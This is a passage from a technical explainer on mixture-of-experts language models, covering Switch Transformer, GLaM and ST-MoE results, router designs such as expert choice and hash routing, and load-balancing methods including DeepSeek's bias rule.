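Sending each token to one expert instead of two halves the expert computation per token, lets each expert reserve room for half as many tokens, and reduces traffic between chips. Fedus and colleagues compared the two approaches using 128 experts on 32 TPU cores. When each expert had room for 1.25 times an even share of the batch, a setting that suits limited memory, the one-expert model reached the target loss in 65.0 hours and the two-expert model in 80.7. With room for twice an even share, the two-expert model was faster, taking 68.7 hours against 72.8.

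In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) revised the advice, recommending two experts per token after experiments with about eight times as much training compute. At equal capacity, the second expert lowered the loss by 0.004, about a twentieth of the gain from tripling a dense model's size, and the difference in speed had become negligible.

### Speedups over T5

The dense baselines for Switch Transformer came from T5, a family of Google encoder-decoder models trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. Switch-Base uses as many FLOPs per token as T5-Base. With 64 experts, it took 60,000 steps to reach the loss that T5-Base reached after 450,000, a 7.5-fold speedup. Measured in hours on the same 32 cores, the speedup was about sevenfold. Switch-Base also reached a given loss 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times as many FLOPs per token. In a multilingual test, the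 sparse model had a lower loss than its dense counterpart in all 101 languages.

Fedus and colleagues then built two much larger models. Switch-XXL has 395 billion parameters and uses as many FLOPs as T5-XXL, the largest T5 model. Switch-C has 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts in every layer, but it is narrower and has only 15 layers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | FLOPs per sequence (billions) | Loss after 250,000 steps | Loss after 500,000 steps |
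|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 0.2 | 124 | 1.599 | 1.556 |
| Switch-Base, 128 experts | 7 | 124 | 1.370 | 1.306 |
| T5-Large | 0.7 | 425 | 1.402 | 1.350 |
| Switch-Large | 26 | 425 | 1.248 | 1.177 |
| T5-XXL | 11 | 6,300 | 1.147 | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 | 6,300 | 1.086 | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 | 890 | 1.096 | 1.043 |

The paper's best-known result is Switch-C's fourfold speedup over T5-XXL. Switch-C uses a seventh as many FLOPs per sequence as T5-XXL and needed half as many steps to reach almost the same loss, so by this count it used about a fourteenth of the FLOPs. The speedup was only fourfold, which suggests that much of this saving was lost when the model ran on real chips.

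Switch-XXL, which was matched to T5-XXL in FLOPs, had a lower loss after 250,000 steps than T5-XXL had after 500,000. The true gap may be wider, because T5-XXL trained on an older version of the web text that contained repeated passages, which are easier to predict.

### What equal computation leaves out

At equal FLOPs, each Switch model in the table stores about 35 times as many parameters as its T5 counterpart. Comparing models of similar storage instead changes the ranking. T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, has a lower loss than Switch-Large, with 26 billion, but does 15 times as much computation. Sparse models needed less computation than dense models to reach a given loss, but more memory. Most comparisons from these years held only computation equal, though researchers later compared sparse and dense models at equal memory as well.

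Fedus and colleagues tried to reduce the memory needed for deployment by using distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large one's predictions. They distilled a Switch model with 3.8 billion parameters into a dense model with 223 million. The dense model kept 29% of the Switch model's advantage over an ordinary T5-Base.

A speedup to a fixed loss is also hard to generalise from, because loss curves flatten as training continues. A small lead in loss can therefore become a large speedup, and its size depends on which loss is chosen as the target. T5-Base's loss, for example, fell by only 0.043 between 250,000 and 500,000 steps, so a model that was 0.043 ahead at 250,000 steps would count as twice as fast. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, credit work from 2022 with a rigorous study of scaling laws, which describe how the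 gain varies with model size and the number of experts.

### Lower loss, uneven fine-tuning

In 2021, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of that task. After fine-tuning, the Switch models outscored their dense T5 counterparts on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by 79.5 to 75.1 at the Base size and 84.7 to 82.7 at the Large size. The gains were larger on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, at 30.7 to 24.5 for Base and 36.9 to 29.5 for Large. On school science questions, Switch-Base did worse than T5-Base on the hard set, and Switch-Large did worse than T5-Large on the easy set.

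Results for the largest models varied more clearly by task. Switch-XXL scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, below T5's 89.3, although its pre-training loss was lower than that of T5-XXL. On TriviaQA it scored 47.5, above T5-XXL's 42.9. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Switch-XXL, which had trained on only about half as much text because Fedus and colleagues cut its training short after it was sometimes unstable.

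Comparing the two large Switch models avoids that problem. Switch-C has four times as many parameters as Switch-XXL but does far less computation per token. The two had similar losses, but Switch-C scored 87.7 on a reading-comprehension test and Switch-XXL scored 89.6. Stored parameters may therefore help most with recalling facts, while other tasks depend more on computation. Fedus and colleagues, however, called the relationship "poorly understood".

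### GLaM and GPT-3

Du and colleagues tested their models with few-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning. This method, which GPT-3 had made popular, puts a few worked examples into the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. Like GPT-3, GLaM is a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right. Every other layer has 64 experts, and each token uses two of them. GLaM activates 96.6 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters per token, compared with 175 billion in the dense GPT-3.

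GLaM's average score over 29 tasks was 62.7 with no examples in the prompt, 65.5 with one and 68.1 with several, compared with 56.9, 61.6 and 65.2 for GPT-3. GLaM needed about half as many FLOPs per token, and its training used 456 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3.

Training GLaM took about a third of the energy of training GPT-3, although it involved slightly more arithmetic. GLaM trained on 600 billion tokens and GPT-3 on about 300 billion. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, that gives 3.5 × 10²³ FLOPs for GLaM and 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The energy saving must therefore come from newer chips and more efficient software. An earlier checkpoint is a better measure of what the architecture contributed. After 280 billion tokens, GLaM already matched or slightly exceeded GPT-3's scores, with half the FLOPs and a sixth of the energy. The experts do not account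 for all of the halving in FLOPs, because GLaM also had different training text, and Du and colleagues showed that filtering web pages for quality improved results.

More efficient training does not always lower electricity consumption, because developers can use the gain to build larger models. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) lists 179 megawatt-hours for training Switch Transformer and 85.7 for the dense T5.

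Du and colleagues also trained their own dense models on GLaM's dataset, which removes the difference in text. These are the average few-shot scores:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Generation tasks | Understanding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.13 | 0.13 | 19.8 | 49.2 |
| 64 experts | 0.15 | 1.9 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| Dense | 1.7 | 1.7 | 42.7 | 59.2 |
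| 64 experts | 1.9 | 27 | 46.8 | 59.7 |
| Dense | 8.7 | 8.7 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| 64 experts | 9.8 | 143 | 53.0 | 63.6 |
| Dense | 137 | 137 | 57.1 | 66.8 |
| 64 experts (largest GLaM) | 96.6 | 1,200 | 61.6 | 71.4 |

The largest sparse model beat a dense model with more active parameters by more than four points on both kinds of task. The pair with about nine billion active parameters nearly tied on average, even though the sparse model stored 16 times as many parameters. Their scores differed widely on some tasks, with the sparse model 11 points ahead on TriviaQA and nine points behind on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. Du and colleagues acknowledge that GLaM needs more chips to hold its parameters, so it is expensive to run when few people are using it.

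### Why sparse models overfitted

Zoph and colleagues returned to fine-tuning. They suspected that sparse models overfit, meaning they fit the training examples closely but do worse on new ones. To test this, they compared a dense model of 0.8 billion parameters with a sparse one of 4.1 billion, which had 32 experts in every fourth feed-forward layer. Both did about the same computation and had trained on 500 billion tokens of the same web text.

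The two models then trained on two SuperGLUE tasks: CommitmentBank, which has 250 training examples, and ReCoRD, which has about 138,000. The sparse model reached perfect accuracy on the training examples sooner in both cases. On examples held back from training, it beat the dense model by several points on ReCoRD but did worse on CommitmentBank. This pattern fits the overfitting explanation, since the sparse model did worse on the small task despite learning its training set faster.

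The final scores are weaker evidence than these learning curves. In a comparison across many tasks, the sparse model scored lower only on the two smallest, with 98.2% against 100% on CommitmentBank and 93.3% against 95.2% on the other. Du and colleagues count 56 validation examples in CommitmentBank, so the difference there is a single answer. On SuperGLUE as a whole, the sparse model scored higher, 87.4 to 85.1.

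Several changes to fine-tuning helped, or at least made it cheaper:

- **Batch size and learning rate.** The sparse model did best with small batches and a high learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step), while the dense model preferred nearly the opposite. Reusing the dense model's settings could hide most of the sparse model's advantage.
- **Dropout inside the experts.** Dropout sets random activations to zero during training. Fedus and colleagues had recommended a higher rate inside the experts than elsewhere, and Zoph and colleagues found that this gave a modest gain.
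- **Freezing the experts.** Updating only the other weights worked about as well as updating everything and saved time and memory. Updating only the experts, which held about 80% of the parameters, gave much worse results.

Switching off whole experts at random did not help. Dropping 10 to 15% of tokens during fine-tuning because experts were full made little difference.

Zoph and colleagues then trained ST-MoE-32B, which has 269 billion parameters and does about as much computation as a dense model with 32 billion. A new penalty on large router scores, the router z-loss, kept its training stable. They deliberately moved away from maximising parameter count, and the model has about a sixth as many parameters as Switch-C but does 23 times as much computation per sequence. It raised the best SuperGLUE score from 90.9 to 91.2 and the best score on hard science questions from 81.4 to 86.5.

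These records showed that a sparse model could fine-tune well, but not how much computation it saved. Zoph and colleagues did not train a 32-billion-parameter dense model for comparison, and ST-MoE-32B does three times as much computation per sequence as T5-XXL. Despite this, it scored slightly below T5-XXL on reading comprehension (90.8 against 91.3) and slightly below the previous best on CommitmentBank. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) later studied fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, and called its pairing with expert models "a winning combination".

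## How does a router decide which experts process a token?

GShard, Switch Transformer, GLaM, ST-MoE and most current models use token choice, in which each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. Researchers have also tried assigning each expert its highest-scoring tokens, solving for the best balanced assignment of tokens to experts, blending experts smoothly, and replacing the router with a fixed table.

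### Four tokens and four experts

Suppose a layer with experts A, B, C and D receives the text "can a can rust", with one token per word. The router's softmax weights are:

| Token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can (verb) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| can (noun) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| rust | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The rules then give these assignments:

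| Rule | can | a | can | rust | Tokens at A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | A | A | B | A | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Top-2 | A, B | A, C | A, B | A, B | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Expert choice, one token each | none | C, D | B | A | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Expert choice, two tokens each | A, B, D | C, D | B | A, C | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Balanced assignment | D | C | B | A | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Hash | C | B | C | D | 0, 1, 2, 1 |

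In the hash row, the router does not use the weights. It divides each token's vocabulary number (here 10 for "can", 5 for "a" and 23 for "rust") by four and uses the remainder to choose the expert, from 0 for A to 3 for D. Both uses of "can" therefore go to the same expert, although one is a verb and the other a noun.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such rules as versions of one optimisation problem. The aim is to choose the token–expert pairs with the highest total score while giving every token the same number of experts and every expert the same number of tokens. Token choice enforces only the constraint on tokens, so most of the work in the example goes to expert A. Expert choice enforces only the constraint on experts, so one token can get three experts and another none. Balanced assignment enforces both, but sends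 the first "can" to its third-best expert.

### Token choice and its score functions

A token-choice router has to turn raw scores into weights. If s is a raw score and f the score function, many models use

gᵢ = f(sᵢ) / Σ f(sⱼ), summed over the selected experts

With softmax, f(s) is eˢ. DeepSeek-V3 used the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and DeepSeek-V4 uses the square root of softplus, √ln(1 + eˢ). All three functions rise with s, so they select the same experts from the same raw scores. The balancing biases covered in the next section can change the selection, but *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that in DeepSeek-V3 they are not used to calculate the experts' weights.

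The functions differ in how they divide the weight between the selected experts, and in how strongly training can move a score. Differentiating the formula gives

∂L/∂sᵢ = gᵢ × r(sᵢ) × (∂L/∂y) · (Eᵢ(x) − y), where r = f′/f

For softmax, r is always 1, which gives the gradient of Shazeer and colleagues' router. For the other two functions it shrinks as the score grows:

| Score function | Weights for scores 2 and 1 | Weights for scores 8 and 4 | r at a score of 8 |
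|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.98, 0.02 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Square root of softplus | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.06 |

The sigmoid levels off at 1, so high scores get nearly equal values, and training can barely change them. The square root of softplus avoids this problem because it keeps growing, but it grows slowly enough to avoid softmax's tendency to give one expert nearly all the weight. DeepSeek may have switched to it for these reasons, though it doesn't explain the change in its description of the architecture.

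Normalising over the selected experts makes their weights add up to one, so only their relative scores matter. With softmax, this gives the same result as applying the softmax to the selected experts alone. Without normalisation, top-2 routing gives the first "can" a total weight of 0.75 and "rust" 0.80, so the size of the layer's output depends on how much weight the router gives the selected experts. The unselected experts' scores also affect the weights, because they remain in the softmax's denominator. An unnormalised sigmoid weight depends only on its own expert's score. Switch Transformer uses one expert per token, so it has to leave the weight unnormalised.

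There is little evidence on which gating function works best. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes normalised softmax weights in the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and more even sigmoid weights in GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-4.5-Air's developers argue that more even weights improve performance. In simulations for *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (2026), the error in a three-expert model's estimated parameters shrank faster with sigmoid gating (roughly as n^−0.49, where n is the number of examples) than with softmax (roughly as n^−0.30). Those models were small statistical classifiers, so the result may not apply to Transformers.

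### Letting experts select tokens

Token choice has two weaknesses that the example makes visible: popular experts get too many tokens, and every token gets the same amount of computation whether it needs it or not. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, reversed the selection to address both. The router still computes a softmax over experts for each token, but each expert then takes the k tokens with the highest weights for it, where

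k = n × c / e

Here n is the number of tokens in the batch, e is the number of experts, and c is the average number of experts per token. Every expert does exactly the same amount of work, without a balancing loss.

With c set to 2, expert choice matched the perplexity of GShard's top-2 routing in less than half as many steps, and each top-2 step took about 20% longer. After fine-tuning on 11 language-understanding tasks, the largest expert-choice model, with 9.8 billion active parameters, averaged 92.6, versus 90.3 for top-2 routing and 89.2 for a dense model with 8.7 billion parameters.

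Most tokens went to one or two experts, 23% to three or four, and about 3% to more than four. In a smaller model, limiting each token to two experts lowered the average fine-tuning score from 84.0 to 83.2, close to the 83.0 of top-2 routing. Most of the fine-tuning gain therefore seems to come from varying the number of experts per token. The limited version still had clearly lower perplexity than top-2 routing, which suggests that spreading tokens evenly across experts has a separate benefit.

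However, expert choice conflicts with left-to-right generation. Suppose each expert takes one token, and the router gave "rust" a weight of 0.30 for expert A instead of 0.60. Expert A would then take the first "can", which otherwise gets no expert. How the first word is processed therefore depends on the fourth. In training, the selection can leak information about later tokens, and during generation those tokens do not exist yet. *Slicing and Dicing* uses token choice partly for this reason, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the dominance of token choice to its compatibility with generation rather than to better optimisation.

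To avoid this problem, Zhou and colleagues suggested putting tokens from the same text into separate groups and running expert choice within each group, so that tokens compete with those from other texts. The problem does not arise in an encoder, which reads its whole input at once. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of T5 with expert choice in the encoder and token choice in the decoder. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes expert choice for diffusion language models, which refine many positions together instead of writing from left to right.

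Sun and colleagues replaced the competition between tokens with a threshold for each expert. Expert i runs on a token if its raw score exceeds cᵢ, and after every training batch the threshold moves slightly:

cᵢ ← 0.999 cᵢ + 0.001 × (k-th highest score for expert i in the batch)

Each expert's threshold comes to approximate the cutoff score that expert choice would produce on a very large batch. Each token can then be routed independently of the others, so the same rule works in training and generation. Expert loads match the target only on average. Because the thresholds take thousands of steps to settle, training starts with 4,000 steps of ordinary expert choice.

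In their largest comparison, models with 2.4 billion total and 0.56 billion active parameters were trained on 11.2 billion tokens. The loss was 2.620 with threshold routing, 2.621 with expert choice and 2.687 with token choice. Token choice would have needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to match the threshold model.

An earlier controlled comparison in *OLMoE* (2024) favored token choice instead. It beat expert choice on every task shown after equal training, although expert choice processed more tokens per second on each chip (29,400 against 24,400). OLMoE's token-choice model was a stronger baseline than Zhou and colleagues' because it never dropped tokens when experts were full. The size of the pool from which experts select tokens may also matter. OLMoE's experts selected from the incoming sequence. Sun and colleagues found that expert choice had a higher loss than token choice with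 a pool of about 2,000 tokens (2.910 against 2.893), but a lower loss with pools of 8,000 or more (2.841 to 2.845). They tested all these models with fixed thresholds, so none could use later tokens. The evidence for expert choice in text generation so far comes from small models with large pools and causal thresholds.

### Routing as an assignment problem

Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, kept one expert per token but required equal loads. If h is a token's vector and w an expert's, their method looks for the assignment a that solves

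maximise Σ hₜ · w_a(t), with T/E tokens for each expert

where T is the number of tokens and E the number of experts. An exact solution for a whole cluster would be slow, so each GPU solves the problem for its own share of the tokens with an auction algorithm, a method that runs well in parallel. Neighbouring tokens tend to resemble each other, so the software first shuffles tokens between GPUs at random. The layer multiplies the chosen expert's output by σ(h · w), which gives the router a gradient even with a single expert.

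Balancing the assignment would leak information about later tokens here too, so after training, the model sends each token to its best expert regardless of load, which differs from the rule used in training. Trained on 128 GPUs for about two and a half days, the model matched a top-2 model and reached a lower perplexity than Switch routing. The balancing needed no extra loss, but the additional shuffle and the assignment take time.

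### Soft routing and flexible numbers of experts

Soft MoE, which Puigcerver and colleagues designed for images, avoids the sudden jumps in output that top-k selection can cause, because it does not select experts. Each expert processes a few weighted averages of all the tokens, and each token receives a weighted average of the results. Every expert therefore learns from every token. But the averages include later tokens, so the original form does not suit text generation. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, neither Soft MoE nor Lory, which blends the experts' weights, has yet shown a system-level advantage in very large text generators.

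ReMoE keeps the experts separate but gives each a weight of max(0, sᵢ) and runs only those with positive weights. An expert's weight shrinks to zero before the expert switches off, so the output does not jump. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues (2024) with this method and with an adaptive penalty that controls how many experts run. However, an expert with a negative score for a token still gets no gradient from it.

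The number of experts per token varies in ReMoE, as it does with expert choice. Top-p routing varies this number more directly. The router adds experts until their combined weight reaches a set minimum, as described in *Mixture of Predefined Experts* (2026). With a minimum of 0.6, the router selects only expert A for "rust" and two experts for each of the other three tokens. The amount of computation is harder to plan, because it rises whenever the router spreads its weights more evenly.

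### A fixed table instead of a router

Hash routing drops the learned router altogether. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, used a table that assigns every vocabulary entry to an expert before training begins:

output = E_hash(token)(h)

The table assigns an expert based only on the token's identity, but that expert still processes the vector h, which contains information from the context. To even out the load, the balanced version of the table assigns tokens in order of frequency, each to the emptiest expert. Very common tokens still prevent perfect balance.

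The main experiments used Reddit discussions and a model with a single expert layer of 64 experts. Only the basis for selecting an expert changed:

| Basis for selecting an expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router (Switch) | 23.65 |
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 |
| Current token, random table | 23.22 |
| Current token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
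| Current token, similar tokens spread out | 23.17 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| Next token (the correct answer) | 1.97 |

A random table for assigning tokens to experts beat the learned router, and with 128 experts the balanced table's lead in perplexity widened to 0.63. Hash routing also outperformed BASE in models with 4.5 billion parameters, and made about 11% more updates per second. But Switch routing had lower perplexity than hash routing with five layers of 16 experts each (23.00 against 23.21) and on a Wikipedia dataset with a vocabulary of 268,000 entries (31.76 against 32.32). Roller and colleagues suggest that learning to route matters more when there are few experts, because with many experts a wide range of assignments can work.

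Hash routing also did worse after fine-tuning in Zhou and colleagues' tests, averaging 81.3, compared with 83.0 for top-2 routing and 84.0 for expert choice.

DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing in its first three layers and a learned router in the rest. DeepSeek-V3 had dense feed-forward networks in its first few layers, but V4 has experts there too. In V4-Pro, the three hash-routed layers hold about 76 billion parameters in routed experts. DeepSeek's account of the design does not explain the choice. One plausible reason is that after so few attention layers, a token's vector still reflects mostly the token itself, so a learned router would have little other information to use. Sun and colleagues kept their first layer dense for a related reason, to allow meaningful routing. Roller and colleagues, however, found that the first layer was the worst place for a hash layer, although even there it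 matched a Switch layer placed later.

A fixed table may also make training more stable. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's training loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. A fixed table avoids this feedback loop because its assignments don't change during training. For learned routers, DeepSeek weakened the loop with "Anticipatory Routing", which selects experts using the model's weights from some steps earlier but computes everything else with the current weights. This adds about 20% to training time while active, so the software turns it on only after the loss jumps and later returns to normal training. V4 also drops V3's limit on how many servers a token's experts may occupy. That limit reduced network traffic but restricted which experts the router could choose.

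### What does learning to route add?

Hash routing works well partly because learned routers often end up assigning tokens in a similar way. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that its router sent tokens such as "an" to the same few experts whatever the context, and concluded that routing followed token identity rather than meaning. A hash fixes this kind of assignment from the first training step, so each expert can specialise in a stable set of tokens. It also keeps the experts in use without a balancing loss.

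The division of tokens among experts must still relate to their content. Selecting experts by position was no better than having no experts, and grouping similar tokens was worse than spreading them out, perhaps because an expert is most useful for telling similar tokens apart. The large gain from selecting by the next token came mainly from leaking the answer. A choice among 64 experts can carry six bits of information, while a perplexity of 24.9 corresponds to 4.6 bits of uncertainty about the next token, so the selection alone can nearly reveal it. When Roller and colleagues instead used a dense model's prediction of the next token, perplexity was 25.02, slightly worse than the dense model's own.

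Theory supports selecting experts by input, but covers less of how a router learns to select them. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers experts that each output a constant. A fixed average of them is also a constant, but top-k routing can approximate any bounded continuous function if there are enough experts. The paper's bound on the worst-case error is inversely proportional to (M/k)^(1/d), where M is the number of experts and d the number of input dimensions. Halving the bound takes 2ᵈ times as many experts, so it is almost uninformative for vectors with thousands of entries.

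Learned routing fared better against unlearned rules in newer experiments than in Roller and colleagues'. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of 76 to 85 million parameters on Wikipedia text. An ordinary learned router reached a perplexity of 32.76, routing by similarity to learned expert vectors 33.93, frozen random vectors 35.03 and a hash 36.04. A dense model with the same amount of active feed-forward computation reached 34.49, better than both unlearned rules. But each unlearned rule had only one training run, and the hash used the token's position, which had already failed as a basis for routing in Roller and colleagues' experiments. The size of the gap is also weak evidence about large models, because each expert had only one hidden unit and the learned router did about 40 times as much arithmetic as the 12 experts it selected. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro,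 a router does less than 1% as much as the experts.

*Self-Routing* (2026) removes the router matrix and takes the expert scores directly from the token's vector. Across three training runs of a GPT-2-style model, this method matched the learned router's validation loss and had higher average scores on four of five language tests. Random routing did substantially worse. The network can evidently learn to encode a useful selection in the token's vector, so learned selection may not need a separate router.

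Trained routers also do not always choose the best experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared their selections with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. In four open models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, the routers chose well on tokens the model predicted confidently. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, router scores barely predicted which experts would give a lower loss, although better selections consistently existed. The paper attributes this to the training method, which computes the loss only for the experts that ran, so the router gets no information about how others would have performed. Retraining only the last layer's router, with all the experts frozen, changed how many competition mathematics problems Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b solved within a fixed number of attempts.

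## How is work spread evenly across experts, and training kept stable?

Token choice does not by itself spread work evenly across experts. Eigen and colleagues found in 2013 that favoured experts learn faster and are then chosen more often than the rest. This feedback can leave some experts with no tokens. Those experts stop learning, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. In the extreme case, the router picks the same few experts for every token, and the layer becomes a small dense layer with many unused weights.

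Even mild imbalance causes problems. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that rarely used experts get too little gradient to learn well, while heavily used ones become bottlenecks. Large models keep their experts on different chips, so a layer can't finish until the busiest chip has finished.

A common measure of imbalance, MaxVio, is the busiest expert's load divided by the average load, minus one. It is 0 when all loads are equal. If each chip holds one expert, a MaxVio of 1 means the expert computation takes twice as long as it would with equal loads. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a sparsity of 64, an expert that got every token would have a MaxVio of 63.

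### A penalty for uneven loads

Shazeer and colleagues used two balancing losses. Fedus and colleagues, following GShard, used a single simpler one for Switch Transformer:

L_aux = α × E × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average router probability for that expert. With four experts and an even load, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, and the loss before multiplying by α is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1. If the fᵢ and Pᵢ values are both 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the same quantity is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08.

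The shares fᵢ come from counting tokens and have no gradient, so the training signal goes through the probabilities. For one token with probabilities pᵢ, in a batch of T tokens, the derivative with respect to expert j's raw score is

(αE/T) × pⱼ × (fⱼ − Σ pᵢfᵢ)

For a token with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum in the brackets is 0.52. The part after αE/T is 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126 for the popular expert and 0.1 × (−0.42) = −0.042 for each of the others. Training therefore lowers the popular expert's score and raises the others' scores.

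This pressure doesn't depend on which expert would predict the next token best, so it can work against the main loss. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 in powers of ten and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing training.

The penalty is also an imperfect measure of load. Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and 60% of tokens go to A, each with a router probability of 0.51, while the other 40% go to B, each with a probability of 0.99. The average probabilities are 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, so the loss before α is 2 × (0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.69) = 0.92. This is lower than the value of 1 for an even load, although A receives 50% more tokens than B.

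### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

A penalty only encourages balance, and Switch Transformer ran on TPUs, whose software needs to know the size of every array in advance. Like GShard, it therefore gave each expert a fixed capacity:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 128 × 1.25 = 160 places. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, 40 of them are dropped, meaning they skip the layer. The eight experts together have 1,280 places for 1,024 tokens, so at least a fifth of the places are empty, and the chips spend time multiplying zeros.

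A higher capacity factor drops fewer tokens but wastes more computation. In Fedus and colleagues' tests with 128 experts, a factor of 1.0 gave a loss of 1.561 after 100,000 steps and a speed of 1,000 examples per second. A factor of 1.25 gave a loss of 1.553 at 910 examples per second, and a factor of 2.0 gave 1.554 at 860. The factor of 1.0 reached a given loss first, about two hours before the factor of 1.25. With the balancing loss, typically fewer than 1% of tokens were dropped.

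In 2022 Gale, Narayanan and colleagues removed this trade-off with MegaBlocks, a GPU library. Earlier software gave every expert a batch of the same size so that one standard matrix operation could process all the batches. MegaBlocks treats the experts' work as a single large matrix product in which most blocks are empty, and computes only the blocks that contain tokens. An expert can take any number of tokens, with padding only to fill its last block. If a block covers 128 tokens, an expert with 200 tokens needs 56 rows of padding and drops no tokens.

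Dropless training has since become common, but balance is no less important, because an overloaded expert now delays the whole layer instead of dropping tokens.

### Balance over which tokens?

The balancing loss depends on which tokens the software counts when computing the shares fᵢ. A training step covers a global batch of many texts, but chips process it in small pieces called micro-batches, which may hold only a few texts. Software usually computed the loss within each micro-batch and averaged the results. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argued that this keeps experts from specialising.

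Suppose experts A and B handle code, C and D handle prose, and one micro-batch contains only code and another only prose. In the code micro-batch, the experts' token shares fᵢ and probabilities are both 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the loss before multiplying by α is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The prose micro-batch also gives 2, although all four experts have the same total load. If the chips first add up their token counts, every fᵢ is 0.25 and the loss falls to 1. Computing the loss separately for each micro-batch therefore penalises specialisation even when the load is balanced over the whole batch, and pushes the tokens of a code file towards all the experts.

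Sharing the counts takes little communication because there is only one number per expert. Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to 42.8 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and found that balancing over the global batch improved both perplexity and scores on practical tasks.

The chips, however, process one micro-batch at a time, so in the example those that hold C and D sit idle while the code is processed. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that, with current methods, a router can be balanced overall and still load the chips unevenly from moment to moment. Balancing within each micro-batch keeps the chips busy, but it leaves experts less room to specialise than balancing over a large batch does.

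### DeepSeek's bias

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), a DeepSeek paper, avoids the conflict between the balancing loss and the main loss by taking balancing out of the gradients. The method gives each expert a bias bᵢ, and the router selects the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the expert's score. The bias affects only the selection, and the weights on the experts' outputs still come from sᵢ alone. After each training step, a simple rule adjusts every bias:

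- If expert i had more tokens than average, bᵢ falls by γ.
- If it had fewer, bᵢ rises by γ.

The new biases apply from the next batch on, so unlike expert choice, the method never uses information about later tokens in the same text to select experts. DeepSeek tested it on models with up to three billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, and reported better balance and better predictions than with the auxiliary loss.

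DeepSeek uses this method in V4 with γ = 0.001. The biases balance the load only over the whole batch, so V4 adds an auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within each text. This loss has a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight Fedus and colleagues gave their batch-level loss.

The rule's weakness is its fixed step size, which gives an expert with 50 times the average load the same correction as one with 1.01 times the average. Even when two biases move in opposite directions, the gap between them changes by only 0.002 per training step, so a gap of 0.2 takes at least 100 training steps to build up. In V4-Pro, with batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, that can use over nine billion tokens. A larger step size would correct imbalances faster but overshoot when the loads are nearly equal.

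The right step size also depends on the scale of the scores. 苏剑林 (2026) (Jianlin Su), in the blog series *MoE World Tour*, argues that 0.001 suits sigmoid scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and that the step size should be retuned for a different score function. DeepSeek kept 0.001 in V4 even though it had replaced the sigmoid. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) introduces another variant, used in Arcee's open 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large. In this variant, the correction grows with the error up to a soft limit and carries some momentum from earlier steps.

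### Quantile Balancing

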